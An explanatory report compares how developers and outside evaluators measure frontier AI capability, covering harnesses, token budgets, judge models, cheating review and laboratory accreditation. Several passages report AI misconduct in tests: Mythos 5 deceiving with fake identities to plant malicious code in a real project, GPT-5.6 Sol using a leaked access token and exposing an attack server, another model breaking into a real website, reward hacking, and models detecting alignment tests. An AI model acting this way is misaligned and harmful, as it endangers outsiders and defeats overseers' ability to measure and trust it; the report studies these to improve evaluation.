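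None of these comparisons cleanly sets a developer's result against an outside evaluator's. The GPT-5 and Llama figures reported by Reuel and colleagues come from organizations that didn't make the models, though LLM Stats may have taken its number from another source. The Llama figures may also be for different models, because Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the comparison doesn't specify one.

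The other three gaps, from Batzner and colleagues, are more useful here because only the harness changed, while the benchmark and the model stayed the same. Anthropic and OpenAI would naturally use their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, while an outsider might well use the benchmark's. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35.6 points higher with Claude Code than with the benchmark's harness. If a law had set its threshold at 50 percent on CORE-Bench Hard, the model would have crossed it with Claude Code but not with the benchmark's harness.

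The developer's harness doesn't always give the higher score, though. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2 percent with Claude Code and 51.1 percent with CORE-Agent, and Sonnet 4.6 also did worse with Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.4 scored 45.1 percent with both Codex and OpenClaw. So an outsider can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed number of points from a developer's score.

### Two analyses of the same cyber test

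Developers and outside evaluators can compare their analyses of a model's behaviour as well as benchmark scores. In October 2026 AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved in a cyber test that AISI ran in July.

AISI tightened its controls on internet access after this test. It had also switched off some safety filters for the test, according to its *Incident Report*. Of the agents that acted outside the exercise, Mythos 5 went furthest, using deception to try to get malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) says it caused no real-world harm.

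AISI's and Anthropic's counts give different rates of unsanctioned actions from the same logs, but they are compatible because Anthropic counted only runs of its own model. AISI reviewed 122 runs across several models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 (8 percent), according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure at 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). AISI attributed 17 of the 19 individual actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

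The two also agree on how bad the conduct was. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

It was harder to establish what the model had thought was happening. In August AISI's researchers still weren't sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In AISI's later analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that its target was a real person with no part in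 the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet after about four of these edits, it usually acknowledged when asked directly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The model kept producing bad arguments that its target was simulated, and all the clearly invalid ones supported the conclusion that let it finish the task. The researchers report that Anthropic had found a similar bias when investigating a separate incident of its own involving Mythos 5. The evidence relies heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't verify either.

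Anthropic and AISI disagree about the newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rates were much lower for Anthropic's more recent models, at 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

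These models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect their limits. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognizing tests. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organizations disagree about whether improved training or test recognition explains the newer models' results.

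The disagreement matters far more than the difference in counts. A score of 0.3 percent is a fair guide to what Mythos 5.1 will do in ordinary use if training improved the models, but it is little guide if the model behaves because it has spotted the test. Repeating the runs would not solve that problem. AISI could look separately at the runs in which a model shows no sign of suspicion, although a model may suspect something without writing it down. Anthropic is best placed to judge the training explanation because it knows how it trained the models, while AISI says that it lacks that information, but Anthropic would also benefit if the explanation were true.

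The two reports are also less independent than two separate tests would be, because they cover the same original runs and the teams discussed their findings before publishing. Their agreement shows that two groups with different interests read the evidence in much the same way, but not that another laboratory running the test would have seen the same behavior. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for a third analysis, which will have the same limitation.

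An outside review can change a developer's own count of incidents even before the reviewer reports anything. After the first incidents came to light, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and announced in July that it had found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. The next month, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

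### How selective publication distorts the comparison

All these comparisons depend on results that somebody chose to produce and was free to publish. A developer can decide not to submit a model. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released the model without first giving it to AISI. The 0.3 percent figure comes from a test AISI ran later, when the model was already on sale.

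Contracts can also keep results from being published, since OpenAI approves its assessors' reports before publication. In the published excerpts of these agreements, OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model and any work the assessor produced using one. The company says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved critical-risk assessments by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. But the approval clause doesn't limit refusals to those two grounds, and the terms of the agreement are confidential. Any findings that an outside assessor couldn't publish would be missing from a corpus like Reuel and colleagues'.

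One of the excerpts exempts results obtained on versions that OpenAI has made generally available. Outside evaluators therefore have more freedom when they test after release, though the developer's published score may come from an earlier checkpoint.

Selective publication can make developers' and outsiders' results appear to agree much more or much less than they do. Suppose that outsiders' scores differ from developers' by a normally distributed amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. If only gaps of 5 points or less are published, perhaps because developers object to the rest, the published gaps will have a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If outsiders publish only when they find a gap of more than 5 points, the standard deviation will be 7.9 points. A reader who sees only the published pairs of scores can't tell which of these has happened, or whether both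 have.

Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering a trial before they run it, so that others can at least see when a result is missing. An evaluator and a developer could register a planned comparison in the same way. The Evaluation Cards format has a field for a link to such a registration, but so far it is empty for every benchmark in the corpus.

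## Why competent evaluators get different numbers

Two careful evaluators can test the same model, make no mistakes and still publish figures that differ by a factor of two. The figures depend on a series of choices each evaluator makes in testing and scoring the model, and researchers have measured the effects of several of them. METR's *time horizon*, an estimate of the length of task a model can complete, involves nearly all of these choices.

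METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks, METR hires skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It tries the model on a small development set, picks a harness and fixes any spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, reviews the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. In outline:

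**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)**

The exponent *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model has a 50 percent chance of completing a task as long as the horizon, so METR calls this length the 50 percent time horizon. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is always shorter and is a quarter as long if *b* is 1. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives 80 percent horizons for cyber tasks, so some of the gap between its figures and METR's headline 50 percent figures comes solely from the different success rate.

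### The model version and the access route

Safeguards can lower a capability score, because a model that refuses a task fails it. METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw written reasoning. An evaluator with only the public product might therefore find less capability than METR did. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report how many results refusals affected.

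Two evaluators can get the same score from a model but reach different findings if only one of them can read its reasoning. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block its release or train the ability out of it. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But Apollo also read the reasoning, and in 52 percent of these runs it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. It found no such signs in the comparison runs.

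*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long, multi-step attack. METR labels its own entry "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". Anyone who compares METR's and AISI's figures for Mythos Preview needs to check which version each tested.

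Providers sometimes serve degraded versions of open-weight models, so METR looks for a host that runs the model stably and correctly. It also looks for one that keeps none of the data, because METR's tasks are private.

### The harness

A long cyberattack can fill a language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Some harnesses use *compaction*, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary of, for example, the passwords the model has found and the routes it has already tried. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction. An evaluator whose harness lacked it would have recorded a lower score for the same model on the same ranges.

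Harnesses with compaction may still differ in when they use it and what the summary keeps. McFadyen and colleagues set theirs to summarize once the text passed 130,000 tokens, about 65 percent of the smallest context window among the models they tested.

A change of harness sometimes makes little difference. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. The researchers reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a shared harness, OpenCode, and matched each run with one in the model's native harness that had the same task, prompt, amount of data and random seed. For each model, they estimated a probability of over 99 percent that the switch changed the cheating rate by less than 15 points. The rate rose for one model and fell for the other.

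On this measure, a swing as large as Claude Opus 4.5's on CORE-Bench Hard is very unlikely for these two models. But the 15-point margin is wide enough to include an effect of 10 points, which could still move a model across a threshold.

### The token and attempt budget

Evaluators cap how long an agent may work, mostly to save money. According to OpenAI's playbook, when AISI raised the cap on a cyber range from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the higher cap. AISI also found that no model it tested could finish a range called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a 10-million-token cap would have reported that none of the models could complete the attack.

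A token cap lowers results most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. In AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. At the current frontier, AISI estimates an 80 percent cyber horizon of about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Measured progress over the past year is also about 60 percent faster with the higher cap, so two institutes using different caps could disagree about how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is.

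Even when evaluators publish their caps, the units may not match. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the contracted evaluator Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or agent steps. Turns vary in length, so the two limits can't be converted directly. McFadyen and colleagues had to use their own logs to estimate other evaluators' limits in tokens. For SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, the limits in published evaluations ranged from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens, a 34-fold difference.

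In its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That increase is 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If a law set its threshold at 20 percent, an evaluator with a 10-million-token cap would measure 17.5 percent and find the model below the threshold, while an evaluator with a 20-million-token cap would measure 22.9 percent and find it above.

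A single attempt at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each, and a small testing body might reasonably do fewer runs.

An evaluator can't correct for a low cap with a standard adjustment, because the effect varies too much between tests. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks, using the same harness throughout and five runs per task in each condition. They compared the usual published budget with a much larger one. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, and estimated the effect of splitting the same number of tokens between ten separate runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

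| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions in one run | Same tokens split over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

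The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 tasks, and the gain from a larger budget varied widely between models. HealthBench gives partial credit, so for the last two columns the researchers counted any score above the median as a success. Still, two evaluators who spent the same number of tokens on HealthBench could differ by 28 points if one made a single long run and the other took the best of ten short runs.

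Scores also depend on whether the model gets feedback between attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the harness indicated whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on the task. Feedback is realistic in a cyber test, because an attacker usually learns at once whether an exploit worked. It is less realistic for an open-ended question that only an expert could mark.

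### How answers become scores

In the institutes' 2024 pilot, Singapore's GSM8K score was several points too low because software failed to extract correct answers. An agent's work is harder to mark. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how far two common methods differ on tau2-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop and must follow a written policy. The benchmark's own method, native scoring, compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. The other method uses a judge model, which reads the transcript.

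Native scoring and the judge model agreed on 56.2 percent of the 2,160 conversations they both scored. When the judge model marked a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow the airline to cancel, and the agent cancelled it anyway. Native scoring failed the agent because the database was wrong, but the judge model passed it after reading a polite conversation that ended well.

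The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed. By these counts, native scoring passed 53 percent of the conversations and the judge passed 96 percent. Two testing bodies with the same logs could have published either figure as the agents' success rate.

The judge's consistency does not rule out this kind of error. A judge that passed everything would agree with itself 100 percent of the time, and it would agree with native scoring on 53 percent of these conversations, because native scoring passes that many. Im's judge agreed with native scoring only slightly more often. Repeating the scoring reveals random error but not leniency, which stays the same from run to run, like a laboratory's displacement in ISO's model. A second body using the same judge model would probably get much the same inflated score, so it would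 not expose the problem either.

To find out which method was more accurate, two people judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 of the conversations, without seeing either method's verdict. When the results were weighted to represent the full set, native scoring agreed with them 82 percent of the time and the judge agreed 58 percent of the time. They also identified 11 cases where the agent had changed the database when it shouldn't have, all of which native scoring failed and the judge passed.

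The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, so a current one might do better. The strongest model Im tried as a judge still passed 6 of the 11. When it was also given the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations the agent had handled properly. The human labels have limits too, since one annotator was Im and the other a colleague. At first they agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in only 65 percent of conversations, which rose to 74 percent after they discussed the criteria.

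Different testing bodies may also show their judges different evidence. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how well developers had built reliability and safety into 30 public agents. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 ratings stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw. The judges were rating engineering rather than capability, but the same thing could easily happen with long agent transcripts, which evaluators often shorten before a judge reads them.

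### Which successes to disallow

A model sometimes gets the right result by cheating, for example by finding a file that contains the answer. Evaluators call this *reward hacking*. OpenAI's playbook reports that METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking. METR says that language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, then several human reviewers examine them and settle the final scores. Without this review, METR could have published the 13-hour figure from the same runs.

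The effect was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons and then acts. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
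| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so with six runs each, about 30 runs determine the far end of the curve. If reviewers change their judgment of a few of those runs, the point where the curve crosses 50 percent can move a long way. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated for one fixed treatment of cheating. The interval for the standard method ends at 40 hours, far below the 270 hours METR would get by counting the same runs differently.

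Evaluators who count cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. The right choice may also depend on what they are trying to measure, since a model that breaks into a scoring system has failed a programming task but has arguably shown some skill at hacking.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own measurements.

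An evaluator's prompt can change how often an agent cheats. *BAITBENCH* compared 552 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent got the standard prompt or a "validity prompt". It found that agents cheated in 61 percent of runs with the standard prompt and 56 percent with the validity prompt. The validity prompt had a bigger effect on what the agents wrote. In pairs where the agent cheated both times, it openly recognized the shortcut as invalid in 9.7 percent of runs with the standard prompt and 26.5 percent with the validity prompt. Reviewers who rely on a model's own words to catch cheating would therefore probably catch more of it with the validity prompt, even where the model behaved the same way.

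### Standard harnesses and strong elicitation

If all testing bodies used one harness, one budget and one set of scoring rules, many of these differences would disappear, but their scores would become worse estimates of what a model can do. For its cyber time horizons, AISI keeps the token cap at 2.5 million so that results stay comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates frontier models' capabilities.

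However, a common token cap affects some models more than others. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low cap hides more of the newer models' ability and makes the gap between generations look smaller.

With strong elicitation, each evaluator builds the best harness it can. Its result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because another evaluator may get a higher score. Averaging different results therefore makes little sense, though it is often reasonable when two chemists get different values for the same sample. If two evaluators using different harnesses get 40 and 60 percent from the same model, the second has shown that 60 is possible. The higher score is better evidence of capability, provided that it didn't come from luck, cheating or leaked answers.

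OpenAI recommends that evaluators choose between these approaches according to the claim they want to support. It advises using a fixed harness, or a fixed set of them, to compare models, and the strongest credible setup to support a claim about how much a model can do. METR's approach falls somewhere in between. It uses the same tasks and scoring for every model but chooses each model's harness from a short list that includes Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When METR expanded its task suite and changed its testing software, it retested models under the new conditions.

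OpenAI also asks anyone who evaluates its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, and it gave METR a setup guide. A shared baseline should help evaluators agree, because their results on it should match, and if they don't, the evaluators can look for a fault before arguing about the model. It also guards against a weak harness, such as CocoaBench's own agent, with which GPT-5.4 scored lower. The request doesn't obviously serve OpenAI's commercial interest, since a stronger harness tends to raise the measured danger of its models.

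But evaluators would then depend on the developer's tool. OpenAI can train its models to work well with Codex and can change Codex at any time. Evaluators can inspect the command-line version, which is open source, and record exactly which version they used. Any fault in it would still affect all their results, and their matching scores would look like independent confirmation. OpenAI also suggests using Codex as a fixed harness to compare coding agents from different developers, which is harder to defend because its rivals did not train their models with Codex in mind. For OpenAI's own models, the sensible course is to base the finding on a second harness that the evaluator controls and use the Codex score as a check.

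### What better reporting would fix

In its playbook, OpenAI says assessment reports should disclose what claim the evaluation supports, what the tasks test, the budget (in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money), and how evaluators checked for cheating and other distortions. OpenAI has since helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessments.

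Readers could reconcile some results without a new test. If evaluators publish the curve of scores against tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, a reader can compare a 50-million-token evaluation with a 10-million-token one by reading the first curve at 10 million. This works as long as the model didn't know its limit and pace itself to fit. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Evaluators could also publish scores with cheating counted in different ways, as METR did. If they release their transcripts, another body can rescore them for far less than the cost of new runs.

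Evaluators may be unable to remove a difference between their tests even after it is disclosed. Learning from a report that a rival had a version of the model without safeguards doesn't give an evaluator access to that version. OpenAI's list also makes an exception for security and confidentiality, which could cover the details that explain why results differ.

In 2026, NIST published documents on automated benchmarks and statistical models for evaluation. Statistical models can estimate how much of a difference in results comes from the budget, the harness or the testing body, but only if the bodies run some of their tests under the same conditions, as with the agent exercise of July 2025.

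## What ISO/IEC 17025 would require of an AI evaluator

Most people who rely on a laboratory's report about drinking water or brake pads can't judge whether the laboratory did the work properly. They rely instead on *accreditation*, in which an authorized body examines the laboratory and formally recognizes it as competent to perform particular tests. The usual standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, whose current edition dates from 2017.

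Much of the standard deals with faults that have made AI results disagree, such as unrecorded settings and undetected software errors. An AI evaluator could meet most of it with existing methods. The hard parts are traceability, because no unit of capability exists, and validation, because nobody knows a model's true capability.

### Who accredits the laboratory, and who checks the accreditor

A laboratory first chooses an accreditation body and lists the tests it wants recognized. The body then reviews the laboratory's documents, assesses its work and has it correct any faults before deciding whether to accredit it, according to *ISO/IEC 17025 Testing Laboratory Accreditation* from ANAB, an American accreditation body. IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* says assessors examine the laboratory's management, staff, methods, equipment and results. The standard applies to organizations of any size,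 so a contracted evaluator with a dozen staff could seek accreditation.

Accreditation covers only a listed set of tests, called the *scope of accreditation*. For example, UKAS, the British accreditation body, issued the electrical testing company Eurofins a *Certificate of Accreditation* that recognizes "technical competence for a defined scope" at the locations in an attached schedule. An AI evaluator that rents its servers from a cloud company would have to agree with UKAS on what counts as its location.

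Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate each accreditation body against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, which lets results from a laboratory accredited in one country be accepted in another. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran another for certification bodies. The ILAC arrangement had 118 signatories from 119 economies, according to *國際認證的(多邊)相互承認協議*, a table from Taiwan's standards bureau (BSMI). Those signatories had accredited about 65,000 testing laboratories, according to *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (2024).

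ILAC and IAF have merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), or Global ACI, which began full operations on January 1, 2026, with a single arrangement that covers what the two older ones did. Existing accreditations carry over, and laboratories may keep using the old marks during the transition. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, joined as a full member and signatory in September (Global ACI, 2026).

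An AI evaluator accredited by one signatory could therefore expect other signatories to treat it as competent. This recognition would not reduce the differences between its scores and those of a laboratory that uses a different harness.

### How it differs from certification and inspection

Companies that develop or use AI can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages AI. A certification body audits the company's policies, responsibilities and handling of risk, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. BSI, a British standards and certification company, was the first certification body UKAS accredited for this work, according to BSI (2025). A certified developer has satisfied an auditor that it manages AI in an orderly way, but the auditor has not measured what its models can do.

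*Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists the standards for each kind of organization. Inspection bodies come under ISO/IEC 17020, and product certifiers under ISO/IEC 17065. An inspector examines an item and often relies on professional judgment to decide whether it meets a requirement. A product certifier attests that a product meets a standard, usually using laboratory results.

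AI evaluators do more than one kind of work. Running a fixed set of hacking tasks is testing. Several weeks of open-ended probing by a specialist looks more like inspection, since another specialist would probe differently. US proposals would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess frontier AI developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an IVO review evidence, conduct or supervise tests, and then decide whether a system meets specified requirements. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 would fit the tests but not the whole decision. According to DAkkS, ISO and its sister organization IEC are developing guidance on how such assessments should work for AI, to be called ISO/IEC 42007.

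### The requirements, one by one

| Requirement | Could an evaluator of AI agents meet it now? |
|---|---|
| Impartiality | Yes, if it manages the risks in its contracts with developers |
| Staff competence | Yes, though nobody has agreed on qualifications |
| Facilities | Yes, with tighter containment than was usual in mid-2026 |
| Traceability | No agreed answer |
| Method validation | In part, but no agreed answer on true capability |
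| Measurement uncertainty | In part; differences between laboratories are mostly unknown |
| Checks on the validity of results | Yes for internal checks; comparisons with other laboratories are rare |
| Reporting | Yes |
| Decision rules | Yes, once somebody has chosen the threshold and the rule |

A laboratory must identify the risks to its impartiality and show how it removes or limits them. ISO/IEC 17025 does not require a laboratory to be independent of whoever made the item it tests, so a developer's own testing team could in principle gain accreditation. Assessors would ask a contracted evaluator how it protects its conclusions when the developer pays for the work or must approve the report.

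The laboratory must also define the competence each job needs and authorize particular people to do it. In an agent test, this matters most for building the harness and reviewing transcripts for cheating. A laboratory could test its reviewers on transcripts with settled verdicts and record how often their verdicts match. This would be useful because even the two annotators in Im's study often disagreed at first about whether an agent had followed the policy. Accreditation bodies would also struggle to find assessors who know enough about harnesses to challenge the people who build them.

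Many evaluators also use a language model as a judge. UKAS asks accredited bodies that use AI in their own work to describe the AI system at a technical level and to document any attempt to delegate decisions to it (*The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, 2026). The 2025 version presented this as an application of existing requirements rather than a new requirement. An assessor could therefore already ask an AI evaluator how it knows that its judge model isn't too lenient.

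To check its results, a laboratory could keep a frozen copy of an open-weight model and retest it every month. If the score changed by more than it usually varies between runs, something in the laboratory's own software would probably have changed. This check might have caught the data library update that changed the questions in Batzner and colleagues' rerun. A closed model is less suitable because its developer can change or withdraw it. Accredited laboratories also compare their results with other laboratories'. New Mexico State University's food safety laboratory takes part in outside proficiency tests for its microbiology, according to NMSU's *Commitment to Quality*, but AI evaluators have no regular equivalent.

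Reporting is the easiest requirement to meet. The report must identify the item, the method, the test conditions and any departure from the method. For an agent, this means stating the model version, harness, tools, budget and number of attempts. Almost all the published results that Reuel and colleagues collected lacked at least one basic setting, and an assessor could make a laboratory correct such an omission. The report must also separate results, such as "the agent solved 31 of 40 tasks", from opinions, such as "the model poses little cyber risk".

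### Containment as part of the facilities

A laboratory must ensure that its facilities don't distort its results and that one test doesn't contaminate another. For a chemist, this may mean clean benches and a steady temperature. When an evaluator tests an AI agent, the test environment consists of the simulated network and everything the agent can reach from it, which may include the internet.

In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which its models went beyond those surroundings during outside tests. One occurred during AISI's cyber test in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol took its two unsanctioned actions in a single run. AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public and used it to look for a way into the simulated network. It also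 made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though the setup didn't work. The test started on July 25, and AISI noticed the unusual traffic on July 28.

The other incident happened at Irregular, which had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. The made-up name of the target company matched a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that models from a few of its customers were involved.

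Both incidents spoiled the results as well as endangering outsiders. If a model breaks into a poorly protected real website, the evaluator has not measured how well it attacks the simulated company. In AISI's test, the runs also contaminated each other, although repeatability assumes that runs are independent. According to AISI, one agent left public messages and accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly treated the task as impossible to solve within its limits.

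AISI is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Irregular wants to recheck every scenario before each run, in case someone has registered a domain that matches an invented name. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on isolation, credential handling, monitoring and stop conditions. An assessor could ask to see all of this under the standard's requirements for facilities. But ISO/IEC 17025 is meant to protect results, so an evaluator's duties to the people its agents might harm would need a firmer basis in law or contract.

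Even a diligent assessor would be unlikely to witness a failure. Irregular says failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, an assessor who read 500 complete transcripts would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding one. Assessing the monitoring that covers every run would make more sense, especially since Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

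Containment also affects the score. An agent without internet access can't download the tools a real attacker would use, so the written method has to specify what network access is allowed.

### Traceability without a unit

*Metrological traceability* is an unbroken chain of calibrations from a result to a recognized reference. A laboratory's scale, for instance, is linked to the kilogram through a series of reference weights. Each step adds measurement uncertainty, so the laboratory can say how far off its result may be. China's accreditation body, CNAS, recognizes a Tsinghua University laboratory in *ISO/IEC 认可证书* (2025) as able to calibrate the magnification of electron microscopes between 1,000 and 1,050,000 times, with an uncertainty of 5 percent.

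Nobody could write such an entry for hacking ability. The number of flags an agent finds is a count and needs no calibration, but there is no reference to calibrate against for the ability that the count is supposed to indicate. METR's time horizon is given in hours, but those hours describe how long certain people took on certain tasks, so a different set of tasks could give a different horizon even with perfect timing. Token budgets have a similar weakness, because models from different developers divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

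*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluation makes little use of metrology and that its results mostly cannot be compared. Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, founded a center for AI and metrology in January 2025 (PTB, 2025), but no institute has defined a unit of AI capability.

When a measurement can't be traced to the international system of units, ISO/IEC 17025 allows the laboratory to use another suitable reference, such as a clearly described method accepted as fit for the purpose. Metal hardness is measured in much this way. A Rockwell hardness number means little apart from its procedure, in which a machine presses a specified point into the metal with a specified force. An AI score could have the same standing if evaluators agreed on one procedure, including the harness and the budget. They have not yet agreed on one, and even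 if they did, the score would only describe performance under that procedure.

### Validation without a known answer

A laboratory that uses a published standard method must verify that it can perform the method properly. A laboratory that develops its own method must validate it, which means showing that the method is fit for its intended use. Most AI evaluators would have to validate their methods, because they write their own tasks and harnesses.

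AI evaluators already do some of what validation involves. Laboratories can vary the test conditions to see how much the result changes, as McFadyen and colleagues did with token budgets, or compare one method with another, as Im did with judge models and database checks. The most direct check is to test something whose true value is known. Chemists can do this by buying a solution with a certified concentration of lead, but no supplier sells AI models with a certified level of hacking ability.

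Each capture-the-flag task has a correct answer. More open-ended work may have no ground truth, as Carro and colleagues note, and evaluators then use measures that don't need one. Even if every task is scored without error, a test gives only a lower bound on capability.

### Uncertainty and the decision rule

An accredited testing laboratory must evaluate the uncertainty of its results, or at least estimate it. An AI evaluator can estimate run-to-run variation by repeating the test, but it must first decide what it is measuring. Suppose a model always solves the same 20 of 40 tasks and fails the rest. Its score on those 40 tasks is 50 percent every time, with no run-to-run uncertainty. If the tasks are a random sample of a much larger set, and the evaluator wants to estimate the model's performance on the whole set, the same score has a standard error of about 8 points. An evaluator that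 doesn't state which quantity it is measuring could defensibly report an uncertainty of zero or of 8 points.

Neither figure includes differences between laboratories. The government institutes' joint exercises produced only rough estimates of those differences, so an evaluator reporting uncertainty honestly would have to either include a wide allowance for them or state that they are excluded.

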